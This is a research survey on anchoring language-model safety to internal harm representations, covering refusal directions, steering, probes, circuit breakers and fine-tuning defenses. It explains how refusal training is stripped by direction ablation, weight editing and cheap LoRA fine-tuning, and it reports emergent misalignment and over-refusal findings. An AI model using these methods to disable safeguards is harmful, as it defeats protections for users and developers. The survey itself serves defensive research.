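# Anchoring AI safety training to harm representations rather than refusal behavior

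## Refusal training, harm representations and fine-tuning

Refusal training is the part of a language model's safety training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. Developers collect requests for things like malware or hate speech, pair each with the reply they want (usually some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and adjust the model until it gives such replies. This works fairly well in ordinary use, but a short round of further training on examples of compliance removes most of the refusals. Measurements inside models suggest that a model often still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones afterwards. The pattern of internal activity that encodes this difference is a harm representation. Several research groups have tried to base safety on this representation, to extend safety training beyond the start of the reply, or to embed it more firmly in the weights,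 hoping the result will survive later training better than refusals do.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B, a Meta model that much of this research uses), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace a token's vector but adds to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step as

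$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t)$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the hidden state, the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term is a small network that works on one token at a time. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it and repeats the process.

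Many properties of a text show up in the residual stream as directions. To find one, a researcher takes a set $D^+$ of, say, harmful requests and a set $D^-$ of harmless ones, records the hidden state that each request produces at some layer and token, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Projecting a new hidden state onto $v$ then gives a reading of the property. Researchers can also intervene by adding $v$ to the residual stream while the model runs (steering) or by removing the component along $v$ (ablation). An intervention is stronger evidence than a reading, because a reading can pick up information that doesn't affect the reply.

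The results depend heavily on the token at which the model's activations are read. Chat software wraps the user's message in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the end of the message and the start of the reply. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last template token, just before the reply begins. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. So a model can, at least in principle, represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

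### Training that grades only the reply

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the supervised version each example is a request $x$ with a wanted reply $y$, and training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is large when the model gives the wanted tokens a low probability. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to them, so that a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 16, that is about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This is why people can fine-tune fairly large models on modest hardware, and why undoing safety training costs so little.

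In its simplest form, refusal training is this same procedure with refusals as $y$. Developers also use preference optimization, which trains the model to favor the better of two replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well. All of these methods grade text without specifying which hidden states should lead to a refusal, so a model can satisfy the training with a very shallow mechanism. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and describe current safety training as constraining mainly the first few tokens of a reply.

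Harmful fine-tuning uses the same loss, with compliant answers as $y$. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that, in experiments on five models, the probability that a reply opens with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 before this training to between 0.03 and 0.07 after it.

### Recognizing harm, avoiding it and producing it

Three properties of a model are easily confused: whether it recognizes harm, whether it is disposed to avoid harm, and whether it can produce harm. A refusal is direct evidence only of the disposition. A model may refuse a harmless request, comply with a harmful one despite recognizing the harm, or try to comply and write nothing usable.

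Pruning experiments, which set selected weights to zero, separate these properties. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that mattered for harmful answers but little for ordinary tasks. Zeroing roughly 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of all parameters sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that bypass refusal. The pruned models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then largely restored the harmful answers, so the pruning had damaged the models' ability to produce them but left much of the underlying knowledge intact.

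Researchers use "recognition" of harm in two senses. Some infer it from a model's hidden states, and others ask the model whether a request is harmful. A result from one method does not establish what the other would show.

### The gating interpretation and its rival

According to the gating interpretation, safety training builds a gate between recognizing harm and replying, and fine-tuning away the refusals breaks the link from recognition to refusal while leaving recognition in place. Orgad and colleagues put it in nearly these terms: safety training calibrates a refusal gate and does not modify the capabilities behind it. (Their own results complicate the second half, since they also found that safety training makes the weights behind harmful answers easier to separate from the rest.)

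Evidence from how models develop is consistent with this. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tracked OLMo 3, an open model with publicly released intermediate versions. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and survived later safety training. The refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its closest precursor. His causal test, which covered only OLMo 3, found that the refusal decision drew on a narrow signal of harm. A weaker comparison suggested that Llama draws on moral content more broadly.

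The rival view is that fine-tuning changes what the model values. It starts from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes the idea, fine-tuning examples are evidence about who is speaking, and the model moves toward whichever persona best explains them. If the examples show an assistant doing harm, that persona may be one who doesn't mind harm.

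There is good evidence that such shifts happen. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make quick money, the resulting model gave a list that began with robbing a bank. The researchers traced much of the change to an internal feature for a "toxic persona". Turning that feature up in the original model produced similar behavior, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed it.

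A fine-tuned model that still recognizes harm could be either obedient or malicious, since a malicious model would recognize harm too. The two views are better tested on questions that don't ask for anything harmful. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse, and it showed no general malice. Its misalignment score was only 7 percent, concentrated in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made that version broadly misaligned too, so a lack of refusals is different from a change in values. Orgad and colleagues also report that pruning the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce the broad misalignment. Both views may well be right about different data, because obeying a user who asks for harm fits an obedient assistant, while giving dangerous advice to a user who asked for honest help fits a malicious one.

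Recognition of harm does not survive every kind of training, which further qualifies the gating interpretation. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found that models kept their explicit judgments of harm after reinforcement learning toward harmful answers but largely lost them after supervised training on such answers.

### Four strategies for sturdier safety

Some defenses target a model's ability to produce harm by disrupting the internal representations that lead to it. Circuit breakers, the best-known example, push the representations behind harmful text away from their original values, so the text becomes incoherent as the model writes it. RepNoise, which Li and colleagues review, trains the representations that harmful text evokes to resemble random noise.

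Other methods keep the ability and try to fix the disposition by linking recognition of harm to refusal, so that one cannot be active without the other. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, which trains hidden states to extend along both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction whenever a request is harmful. It also trains outputs through an added loss on refusal text. The method is meant to defend against cleverly worded prompts, and the paper explicitly excludes attackers who change the weights. That exclusion matters because later training could undo the new link, which is itself stored in the weights.

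A more conservative approach still trains the model's outputs but extends refusal throughout the reply. If ordinary safety training mostly shapes the opening words, little stops a model once it has begun to comply. Deep safety alignment aims for training that also affects later words, for instance by teaching the model to break off a harmful answer partway through.

The remaining strategy makes the weights hard to retrain. In TAR, a method that combines adversarial training with meta-learning, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the starting weights so that the simulated attack gains little. This strategy targets how the weights respond to future updates, rather than outputs or representations alone. Vaccine pursues the same goal by perturbing hidden states during safety training until the model's safe answers withstand the perturbation. RepNoise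 also partly fits this strategy, since it is meant to stop an attacker from recovering harmful abilities.

### Three fine-tuning settings

What it means for a defense to survive fine-tuning depends on who does the fine-tuning and what they control.

When fine-tuning erodes a model's safety, the erosion is often a side effect of adapting the model to a task such as legal work or mathematics. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training on mathematical reasoning made the model s1.1-7B significantly more compliant with harmful requests. A defense survives this kind of ordinary fine-tuning if the model still refuses harmful requests about as often as before and has learned its task. Since no one is trying to beat the defense, its average result over typical fine-tuning datasets is a fair test.

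In a fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights, and the customer uploads data and uses the resulting model through an interface. Some customers will upload harmful examples, perhaps as a small share of an innocent-looking dataset. But the provider runs the training, so it can screen the data, mix in safety examples, constrain the updates or repair the model afterwards. Safety training survives in this setting if the final model still refuses harmful requests, whatever data got past the screening, and honest customers still get the improvement they wanted.

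Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train them without oversight. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that defenses that operate during or after fine-tuning depend on central control, so open-weight models have only the protections their developers built in before release. Attackers choose the data, the method and the number of training steps, and can try again after a failure, so withstanding one attack proves little. Hossain and colleagues run 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of attack and model and report the most harmful result. A defense succeeds in this setting if no attempt within a stated budget produces a model that is both harmful and useful. The budget has to be stated because claims of resistance vary widely. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which Casper and colleagues (2025) noted that defense researchers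 often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred.

An attack can make a model score as highly harmful but may leave it too damaged to help anyone do harm. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for maximum harmfulness, Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They accept only attacks that lower the original MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth. The same check applies to defenses, because a defense that ruins the model also produces low harmfulness scores, but no one would want to release that model.

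### Measures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. The measured rate depends heavily on how researchers decide which answers count as harmful. A common shortcut is to search replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which gives a refusal rate. If researchers treated every other reply as a successful attack, they would count gibberish as harmful.

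The StrongREJECT score avoids this by grading each answer from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is, so an answer that agrees to help but offers nothing usable scores low. Studies usually report an average over many requests, so a score of 0.5 can mean that half the answers were fully harmful or that all of them were vague.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers measure it with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill the lights in a room. Any defense can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests of every kind, so the attack success and over-refusal rates are hard to interpret separately.

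A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's hidden states. Its accuracy is the share of new texts it classifies correctly. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model acts on it. The probe for moral content that Reblitz-Richardson used scored 100 percent at all 25 stages of OLMo 3's training that he examined, including stages before any refusal training. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the model's main moral directions by about 40 degrees but left that accuracy unchanged. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports that harmfulness directions rotated by an average of 54.4 degrees after undefended harmful fine-tuning. Given the OLMo 3 result, this rotation does not show that the model has stopped recognizing harm, but a monitor or defense built on the old direction may misread the new states.

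## Probing and steering studies of harm recognition after fine-tuning

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that changing one direction in the residual stream could turn refusal off or on. Many later papers extend this result or dispute what the direction represents.

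The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average hidden states for the two sets, which gave a candidate direction for every layer and every template token after the instruction. They chose the direction that stopped refusals of harmful requests when removed and caused refusals of harmless requests when added, while otherwise changing the model's behavior as little as possible. After they removed it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful."

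Arditi and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the added direction made yoga look dangerous to the model or only forced a refusal, for which the model then made up a reason.

They also tested removing the direction permanently by editing the weights. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, reached 61 to 80 percent in three Llama 2 models. With Llama 2's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it was 4 to 23 percent. The system prompt made little difference in Qwen models. Llama 2 could apparently still decline many requests without the direction, which suggests that its refusals had more than one source.

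Later studies suggest that refusal does not depend on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and replies in which a model says it lacks some ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them has much the same effect, but ablating one leaves other refusal components in place. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. "The refusal direction" is therefore a useful simplification, and removing or restoring it does not necessarily remove or restore all refusal.

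### Separating harmfulness from refusal

The harmful requests in an experiment like this are also the ones the model refuses, so subtracting averages can't separate harm from refusal. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, using Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy.

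Leaving out the template tokens that follow the instruction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama 2, from 96 to 58.9 percent in Llama 3 and from 98 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2. The models processed the whole request either way, so part of the decision to refuse seemed to form afterward, at the template tokens. This observation led to a comparison of two token positions.

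To find out what each position encodes, the researchers averaged the hidden states of refused harmful instructions and of accepted harmless ones at every layer. Call the two averages at the last instruction token $\mu^l_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu^l_{\text{harmless}}$. The harmfulness direction is the first minus the second, and the refusal direction is the matching difference between refused and accepted instructions at the last template token. To score a new request, they measured how much closer its hidden state lies to the harmful average than to the harmless one, and averaged the result over all $L$ layers:

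$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\!\left(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\!\left(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

A request with a positive score counts as harmful. In an invented model with two layers, suppose a request has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the harmful average and 0.65 with the harmless one at layer 1, a difference of 0.15. At layer 2 the similarities are 0.70 and 0.75, a difference of −0.05. The score is the mean of the two differences, (0.15 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.05, so the request counts as harmful even though it is closer to the harmless average at layer 2. A refusal score uses the same calculation with the states and averages at the last template token.

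At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the models had answered mostly fell on the harmful side, and harmless requests that they had refused mostly fell on the harmless side. At the last template token, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. Other findings are broadly consistent with this. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmfulness directions separate conversations more reliably than refusal-related directions do, and Chua and colleagues found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

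Grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also used steering. Adding either direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse them, up to 94 percent of the time for the harmfulness direction and 100 percent for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Since both directions produce refusals, counting refusals can't show that the directions do different things.

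The researchers therefore designed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. After the instruction, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, the right answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. A direction that makes the instruction seem harmful should flip the answer to "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusing should leave it at "No".

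Adding the harmfulness direction flipped answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". In the reverse test, subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful instructions led the model to answer "No", as if the instructions were harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is the best evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model interprets the request, and it also favors the second reading of the yoga reply.

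The two directions clearly behave differently, but some of the contrast may come from where the researchers applied them. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all the input tokens, including the question and the template, because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. They also had to reword the question for Llama 3, because the smaller models sometimes ignored it and answered the original instruction.

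### What harmful fine-tuning leaves behind

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful instructions outside the training data, but the harmfulness score of those instructions barely changed, even with more training examples. In the invented example, the score might fall from 0.05 to 0.04 while the reply changes from a refusal to a full answer.

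Two details limit what the result shows. The model generated the compliant answers itself, so they were probably fairly likely under its distribution, and learning to give them may have required less internal change than learning answers from another source. Zhao and colleagues also don't say whether they recomputed the harmful and harmless averages after fine-tuning. If they kept the old averages, a stable score means that the geometry stayed the same. If they recomputed them, the states could have moved a long way and still formed two groups.

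An appendix to the same study weakens the case for the simplest form of the gating interpretation. The researchers compared hidden states at the last template token for harmless instructions and for harmful instructions that the fine-tuned model accepted. The difference was still a refusal direction, since steering along it made a model refuse harmless requests nearly as well as steering along the original direction had. Its effect weakened only slightly with more training examples.

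Harmful requests evidently still produce the refusal signal after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning did not cut the link between recognizing harm and that signal. The break may instead lie between the signal and the words of the reply. The signal may also still reach the output but be too weak to cause a refusal, since steering adds it to many tokens at full strength while a real request may produce it at only a few. Knowing whether the researchers steered the original model or the fine-tuned one would help decide between these explanations, but this isn't clear. Either way, "weakened" or "overruled" describes the evidence better than "disconnected".

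*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* tests harm recognition with probes instead of averages. The researchers fine-tuned three models (Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B) on 300 harmful instructions with compliant answers. Before and after this training, they fitted a linear probe at each layer of each model to distinguish 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 harmless ones. They measured the probes by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

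After fine-tuning, the AUC in late layers stayed above 0.97 in all three models, and the curves before and after training nearly overlapped. But attack success on the cybersecurity part of HarmBench rose from between 8 and 31 percent to 98.5 percent in Qwen, 97.0 percent in Llama 3.1 and 97.5 percent in Llama 3.2. A model that answers almost every harmful request can evidently still contain the information needed to tell which requests are harmful.

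The researchers note that they trained a new probe for each version of each model. The result therefore shows that some linear boundary still separates the two sets, not that the old boundary still works. The average rotation of 54.4 degrees mentioned earlier has a cosine of about 0.58, so if the distance between harmful and harmless states stayed the same, a detector fixed on the old direction would pick up only about 58 percent of the original separation. That might still be enough to classify requests, but with far less margin.

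A high AUC was also fairly easy to achieve. Reblitz-Richardson's moral-content probe was already perfect at stages of OLMo 3's training before any refusal training, so a few hundred examples of compliance were unlikely to erase something similar. The cybersecurity probes were tested on new requests from the same collection, so it is unclear whether they would detect another kind of harm.

The probes still separated harmful from harmless requests at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues locate refusal. This fits the appendix finding that a refusal-like signal remains after the model stops refusing.

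Two behavioral results from the same models are also hard to explain with a simple gate. After fine-tuning on another harmful dataset, Qwen often began with a refusal and then produced harmful content anyway, including for 22 of the 32 requests where the chance of a refusing start was above 0.9. After the main harmful fine-tuning, the five models tested refused an average of 59 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, compared with 4 percent before. A model that had simply lost its refusals wouldn't do that. The cause is unclear, but these models seem to have kept the ability to refuse and lost its connection to actual harm.

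Researchers can also measure recognition by asking the model to judge harm, which gives less reassuring results. Kabir and Tiganj found that supervised training on harmful answers largely destroyed models' explicit judgments of harm, whereas the same general kind of training left the probes' AUC intact. The models and data differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that information about harm can remain in the hidden states after the model has stopped using it even to answer a question about harm.

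### How harm information reaches the refusal

If a model still recognizes harm after it stops refusing, the part that connects recognition to refusal is worth studying. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for it among attention heads, which move information from one token to another. He compared matched pairs of prompts, one sensitive and one not, in Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, using political censorship and harmful requests as test cases.

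In each model he identified a "gate" head in a middle layer that appears to start the process, and later "amplifier" heads that strengthen the push toward refusal. When he replaced the gate's activity on a sensitive prompt with its activity on the matched harmless prompt, the difference in how the model treated the two prompts shrank by 1.1 percent in Qwen, 3.4 percent in Phi and 8.5 percent in Gemma. Disabling Qwen's gate weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads he tested.

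Those effects are real but small, and they barely change the models' replies. Phi still refused all 30 test prompts after its gate was disabled. Disabling 26 heads across several layers cut refusals to 18, and a similar intervention in Gemma changed only one refusal out of 30. The link from recognition to refusal is therefore spread over many components, and the "gate" is not a single switch. Fine-tuning could weaken such a link in many places at once. Frank's circuit experiments compare prompts within released models, so they show where fine-tuning could weaken the link but not where it does.

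In an earlier study by Frank, probes detected political sensitivity in four models with 94 to 99 percent accuracy on categories they had not been trained on. The models nonetheless answered Chinese political questions very differently. Qwen2.5 7B produced propaganda in 94 percent of cases, while GLM-4 9B gave accurate answers in 88 percent. Frank also warns that probes can reach 100 percent accuracy on randomly shuffled labels, and only the test on unseen categories exposed these false successes.

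Reblitz-Richardson tested which information about harm OLMo 3 uses when deciding whether to refuse, by swapping progressively larger parts of the moral representation between the requests in 42 matched pairs. As the parts grew, the model's moral judgments followed the swapped content more closely. Its refusals did not change further after he had swapped a single harm direction, and about three quarters of what drove them lay outside the moral representation. Removing the refusal direction reduced OLMo's refusal rate from 25 percent to zero but left its performance on moral judgments almost unchanged (0.73 compared with 0.75).

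The connection between judging a request harmful and refusing it also depends on the kind of harm. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction for each of 11 risk categories and subtracted the part that all categories share. They added what remained to harmless requests. In Qwen2.5 7B, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of requests the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but caused refusals only 1 percent of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised harm judgments by only 5.1 points, but caused refusals 7.1 percent of the time.

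These are the extreme cases, and across categories the effects on harm judgments and refusal did tend to rise together. But the categories that most affected harm judgments were similar in all three models Park and colleagues tested, while the effects on refusal varied more between models. This suggests that models learn to recognize harm in similar ways, but that how recognition leads to refusal depends more on the particulars of each model's training. That is roughly what the gating interpretation predicts, although the studies cover only a few models of similar size.

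### Collapsed representations in guard models

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report what looks like direct counterevidence in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They fine-tuned three guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests for other systems, on 2,000 ordinary instruction-following examples with no harmful content. In Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, the internal distinction between harmful and harmless prompts disappeared. Its Fisher score, which divides the distance between the average harmful and harmless states by the spread within each group, fell from 0.68 to 0.00. Its rejection rate for harmful prompts fell from 85 percent to zero.

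If this were typical, harm recognition would be a poor foundation for safety training. But the fine-tuned Granite Guardian didn't start complying with harmful prompts either. Its outputs on all 20 harmful test prompts were ambiguous, and the researchers describe them as off-topic and incoherent. When a model's average states for two quite different sets of prompts coincide, it has probably stopped representing much about its input. This looks like general breakdown, so it is weak evidence about whether a working model can lose its ability to recognize harm.

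There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. The researchers identified refusals by keyword, which is a poor fit for models that output safety labels, and even the unmodified LlamaGuard gave ambiguous outputs 90 percent of the time. The paper also gives conflicting values for the distance between Granite Guardian's harmful and harmless averages, with 12.19 and 20.39 before fine-tuning and 11.36 and 2.80 after repair.

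WildGuard, the third model, fits the gating pattern better. Its refusals fell from 35 to 5 percent while its Fisher score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, although the raw distance between the averages shrank. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues attribute this to a change in the decision process above the safety representation. The test used only 20 prompts, so neither result is strong evidence. Still, the Granite Guardian case shows that fine-tuning can damage harm representations, so a defender would want to check for this in each model.

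### From persistent recognition to anchored defenses

The argument for anchoring safety to harm representations is that harmful fine-tuning removes refusals but leaves recognition of harm mostly in place, so a safeguard tied to recognition should last longer than one tied to the opening words of a refusal. The studies above provide decent support for the premise about fine-tuning, but the conclusion that such a safeguard would last longer needs much more evidence.

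The case for anchoring safety to harm representations is strongest for a monitor outside the model's own decision process. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, which flags a request when its harmfulness score is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and no second model. Because the score barely changed in their fine-tuning test, Latent Guard would have kept flagging the harmful requests that the fine-tuned models accepted. A provider that hosts fine-tuned models could use such a monitor, but anyone running an open-weight model could leave it out.

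Even a working monitor can miss harms that the model itself does not recognize. Among harmful requests that the original models had wrongly accepted, Latent Guard caught 93.9 percent with Llama 2 but only 59.3 percent with Llama 3 and 54.6 percent with Qwen2. Persuasively worded requests sometimes changed the harmfulness score itself, and Latent Guard caught between 42 and 75 percent of these requests, still far more than the dedicated guard model Llama Guard 3. On a moderation dataset unlike the examples it was built from, the Qwen2 version detected only 20 to 51 percent of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from each category raised this to between 83 and 95 percent. So an anchored defense, much like refusal training, covers the kinds of harm its builders thought to include.

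A defense inside the model has a further problem, because the model may not use all the information that can be decoded from it. Preserving a pattern that no later layer depends on would protect nothing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) argues that an intact but unused harm signal needs a better connection to behavior, while a degraded signal needs better safety data, and that refusal rates can't distinguish the two situations. The researchers tried to distinguish them with a probe but withdrew the attempt because the probe worked reliably on only two of the 14 text encodings that had passed a standard statistical test. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* draws a similar lesson from its own probes, and its defense, SAFEHOLD, protects the model's replies during fine-tuning without relying on the surviving harm information.

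A model can also recognize harm without being disposed to avoid it. After its refusal direction was removed, OLMo 3 still made moral judgments about as well as before, but this did not make it refuse. If fine-tuning has given a model a persona that is indifferent to harm, strengthening its recognition of harm may not make it avoid harm. This objection applies most to methods such as HARC, which depend on recognition leading to refusal. It applies less to a defense that makes harmful text incoherent, since that defense doesn't need the model to be disposed to avoid harm.

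Perhaps the most serious weakness is that recognition may survive only because fine-tuning has had no reason to change it. A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is $z = wa + b$, where $a$ is the strength of its harm representation, $w$ is the strength of the link to refusal and $b$ is a general readiness to refuse. Let the probability of refusal be $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training on a compliant answer lowers the loss $\mathcal{L} = -\log(1-\sigma(z))$, and the pressure on the link and on the harm representation is

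$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \sigma(z)\,a, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = \sigma(z)\,w$$

With $a = 4$, $w = 1$ and $b = -1$, the refusal probability is about 0.95. The pressure on the link is 3.8 and the pressure on the harm representation is 0.95, so training mostly weakens the link and recognition survives. If a defense strengthens the link to $w = 4$, both pressures rise to about 4. The more strongly a defense ties refusal to recognition, the more an attacker's training can reduce refusal by damaging recognition. Real fine-tuning spreads its changes over millions of weights, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the same logic applies to any defense that uses harm representations to block compliance.

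None of the fine-tuning results above test this situation. In all of them, the harm representation had little effect on whether the training succeeded, so there was little pressure for the training to change it.

Anchored defenses may be hard to remove, though not necessarily permanent, because a model plausibly needs its harm representations to do harm competently. Writing a convincing scam message requires some grasp of deception, so an attacker who erases that grasp may end up with a useless model. But Park and colleagues found that for several categories, what remained after they removed the shared harm component hardly affected harm judgments and seemed mostly to represent the subject matter. If a model can represent fraud as a topic without representing it as harmful, fine-tuning might suppress its judgment that fraud is harmful without removing its skill at fraud.

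A proper test of the inference would be to fine-tune a model whose defense already depends on its harm representation, then read that representation with both the original probe and a newly trained one. If only the new probe worked, the information would still be present but in a form the defense could no longer use. If both probes failed while the model could still produce useful harmful answers, fine-tuning would have removed its ability to recognize harm but not its ability to produce those answers. The results would support the inference only if both probes and the defense still worked.

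## Circuit breakers and representation rerouting

Circuit breakers disrupt the hidden states behind harmful text, so a model that starts to comply with a harmful request writes nonsense. They don't rely on the model's disposition to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* as an alternative to refusal training and to adversarial training, in which developers train a model against known attacks. The researchers argue that both of these older methods teach the model to enter a refusing state but leave the harmful states intact, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them.

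Circuit breakers aim to stop a harmful output whatever prompted it. People can ask for malware in countless ways, but successful requests produce much the same text. Zou and colleagues reason that the hidden states behind this text don't depend on the attack either, so a defender needs good coverage of harmful outputs but doesn't have to anticipate attacks. A model also writes its reply token by token, so an attack has to keep it producing harmful text throughout, which gives the defense many chances to interfere. Whether different attacks produce similar hidden states has to be tested.

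### Harmful replies without their requests

Representation rerouting, the main version of the method, uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text, and training should disrupt the model's internal states when it processes this text. The retain set contains text the model should process as before. To build the circuit breaker set, the researchers had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and replies, and discarded any that closely resembled HarmBench's test requests. The retain set combined ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset with the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest.

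This is harder with models that already refuse harmful requests. When Llama 3 reads a harmful request, its hidden states may mostly reflect the coming refusal. Training that disrupted those states would damage the refusal and could miss the states that arise when the model complies. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the harmful requests from the examples and kept the harmful replies. With no request to refuse, the model should process the reply much as it would process its own harmful text after a successful attack. They also added refusals to Llama 3's retain set, so that the circuit breaker would be a second safeguard when refusal fails.

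Across six test conditions on Llama 3, adding refusal-bypassing text to the circuit breaker set lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8 to 2.5 percent. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6 percent, but made the model less capable.

The researchers also trained a separate version of Llama 3 on each of six categories of harm. Each version resisted its own category best, and training on a broad category such as harmful and illegal activities carried over to other harms better than training on cybercrime did. The choice of category mattered less for Mistral 7B. Like the Latent Guard monitor, a circuit breaker may therefore generalize well to new attacks but poorly to new kinds of harm.

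### The two losses

During training, a frozen copy of the original model and a copy with trainable LoRA matrices read the same text. Call the original hidden state $h$ and the new one $h'$. The rerouting loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ applies to the circuit breaker set and the retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ to the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \|h - h'\|_2$$

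The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two states. Suppose a harmful text originally produces the two-number state (3, 4). If training moves it to (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine and the loss are both 24/25 = 0.96. If training moves it to (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the loss is 0. Stretching the original state to (6, 8) would leave the loss at 1, because the direction doesn't change. Reversing it to (−3, −4) gives a cosine of −1, but the loss is the maximum of the cosine and 0, so pushing a state past a right angle doesn't lower the loss any further.

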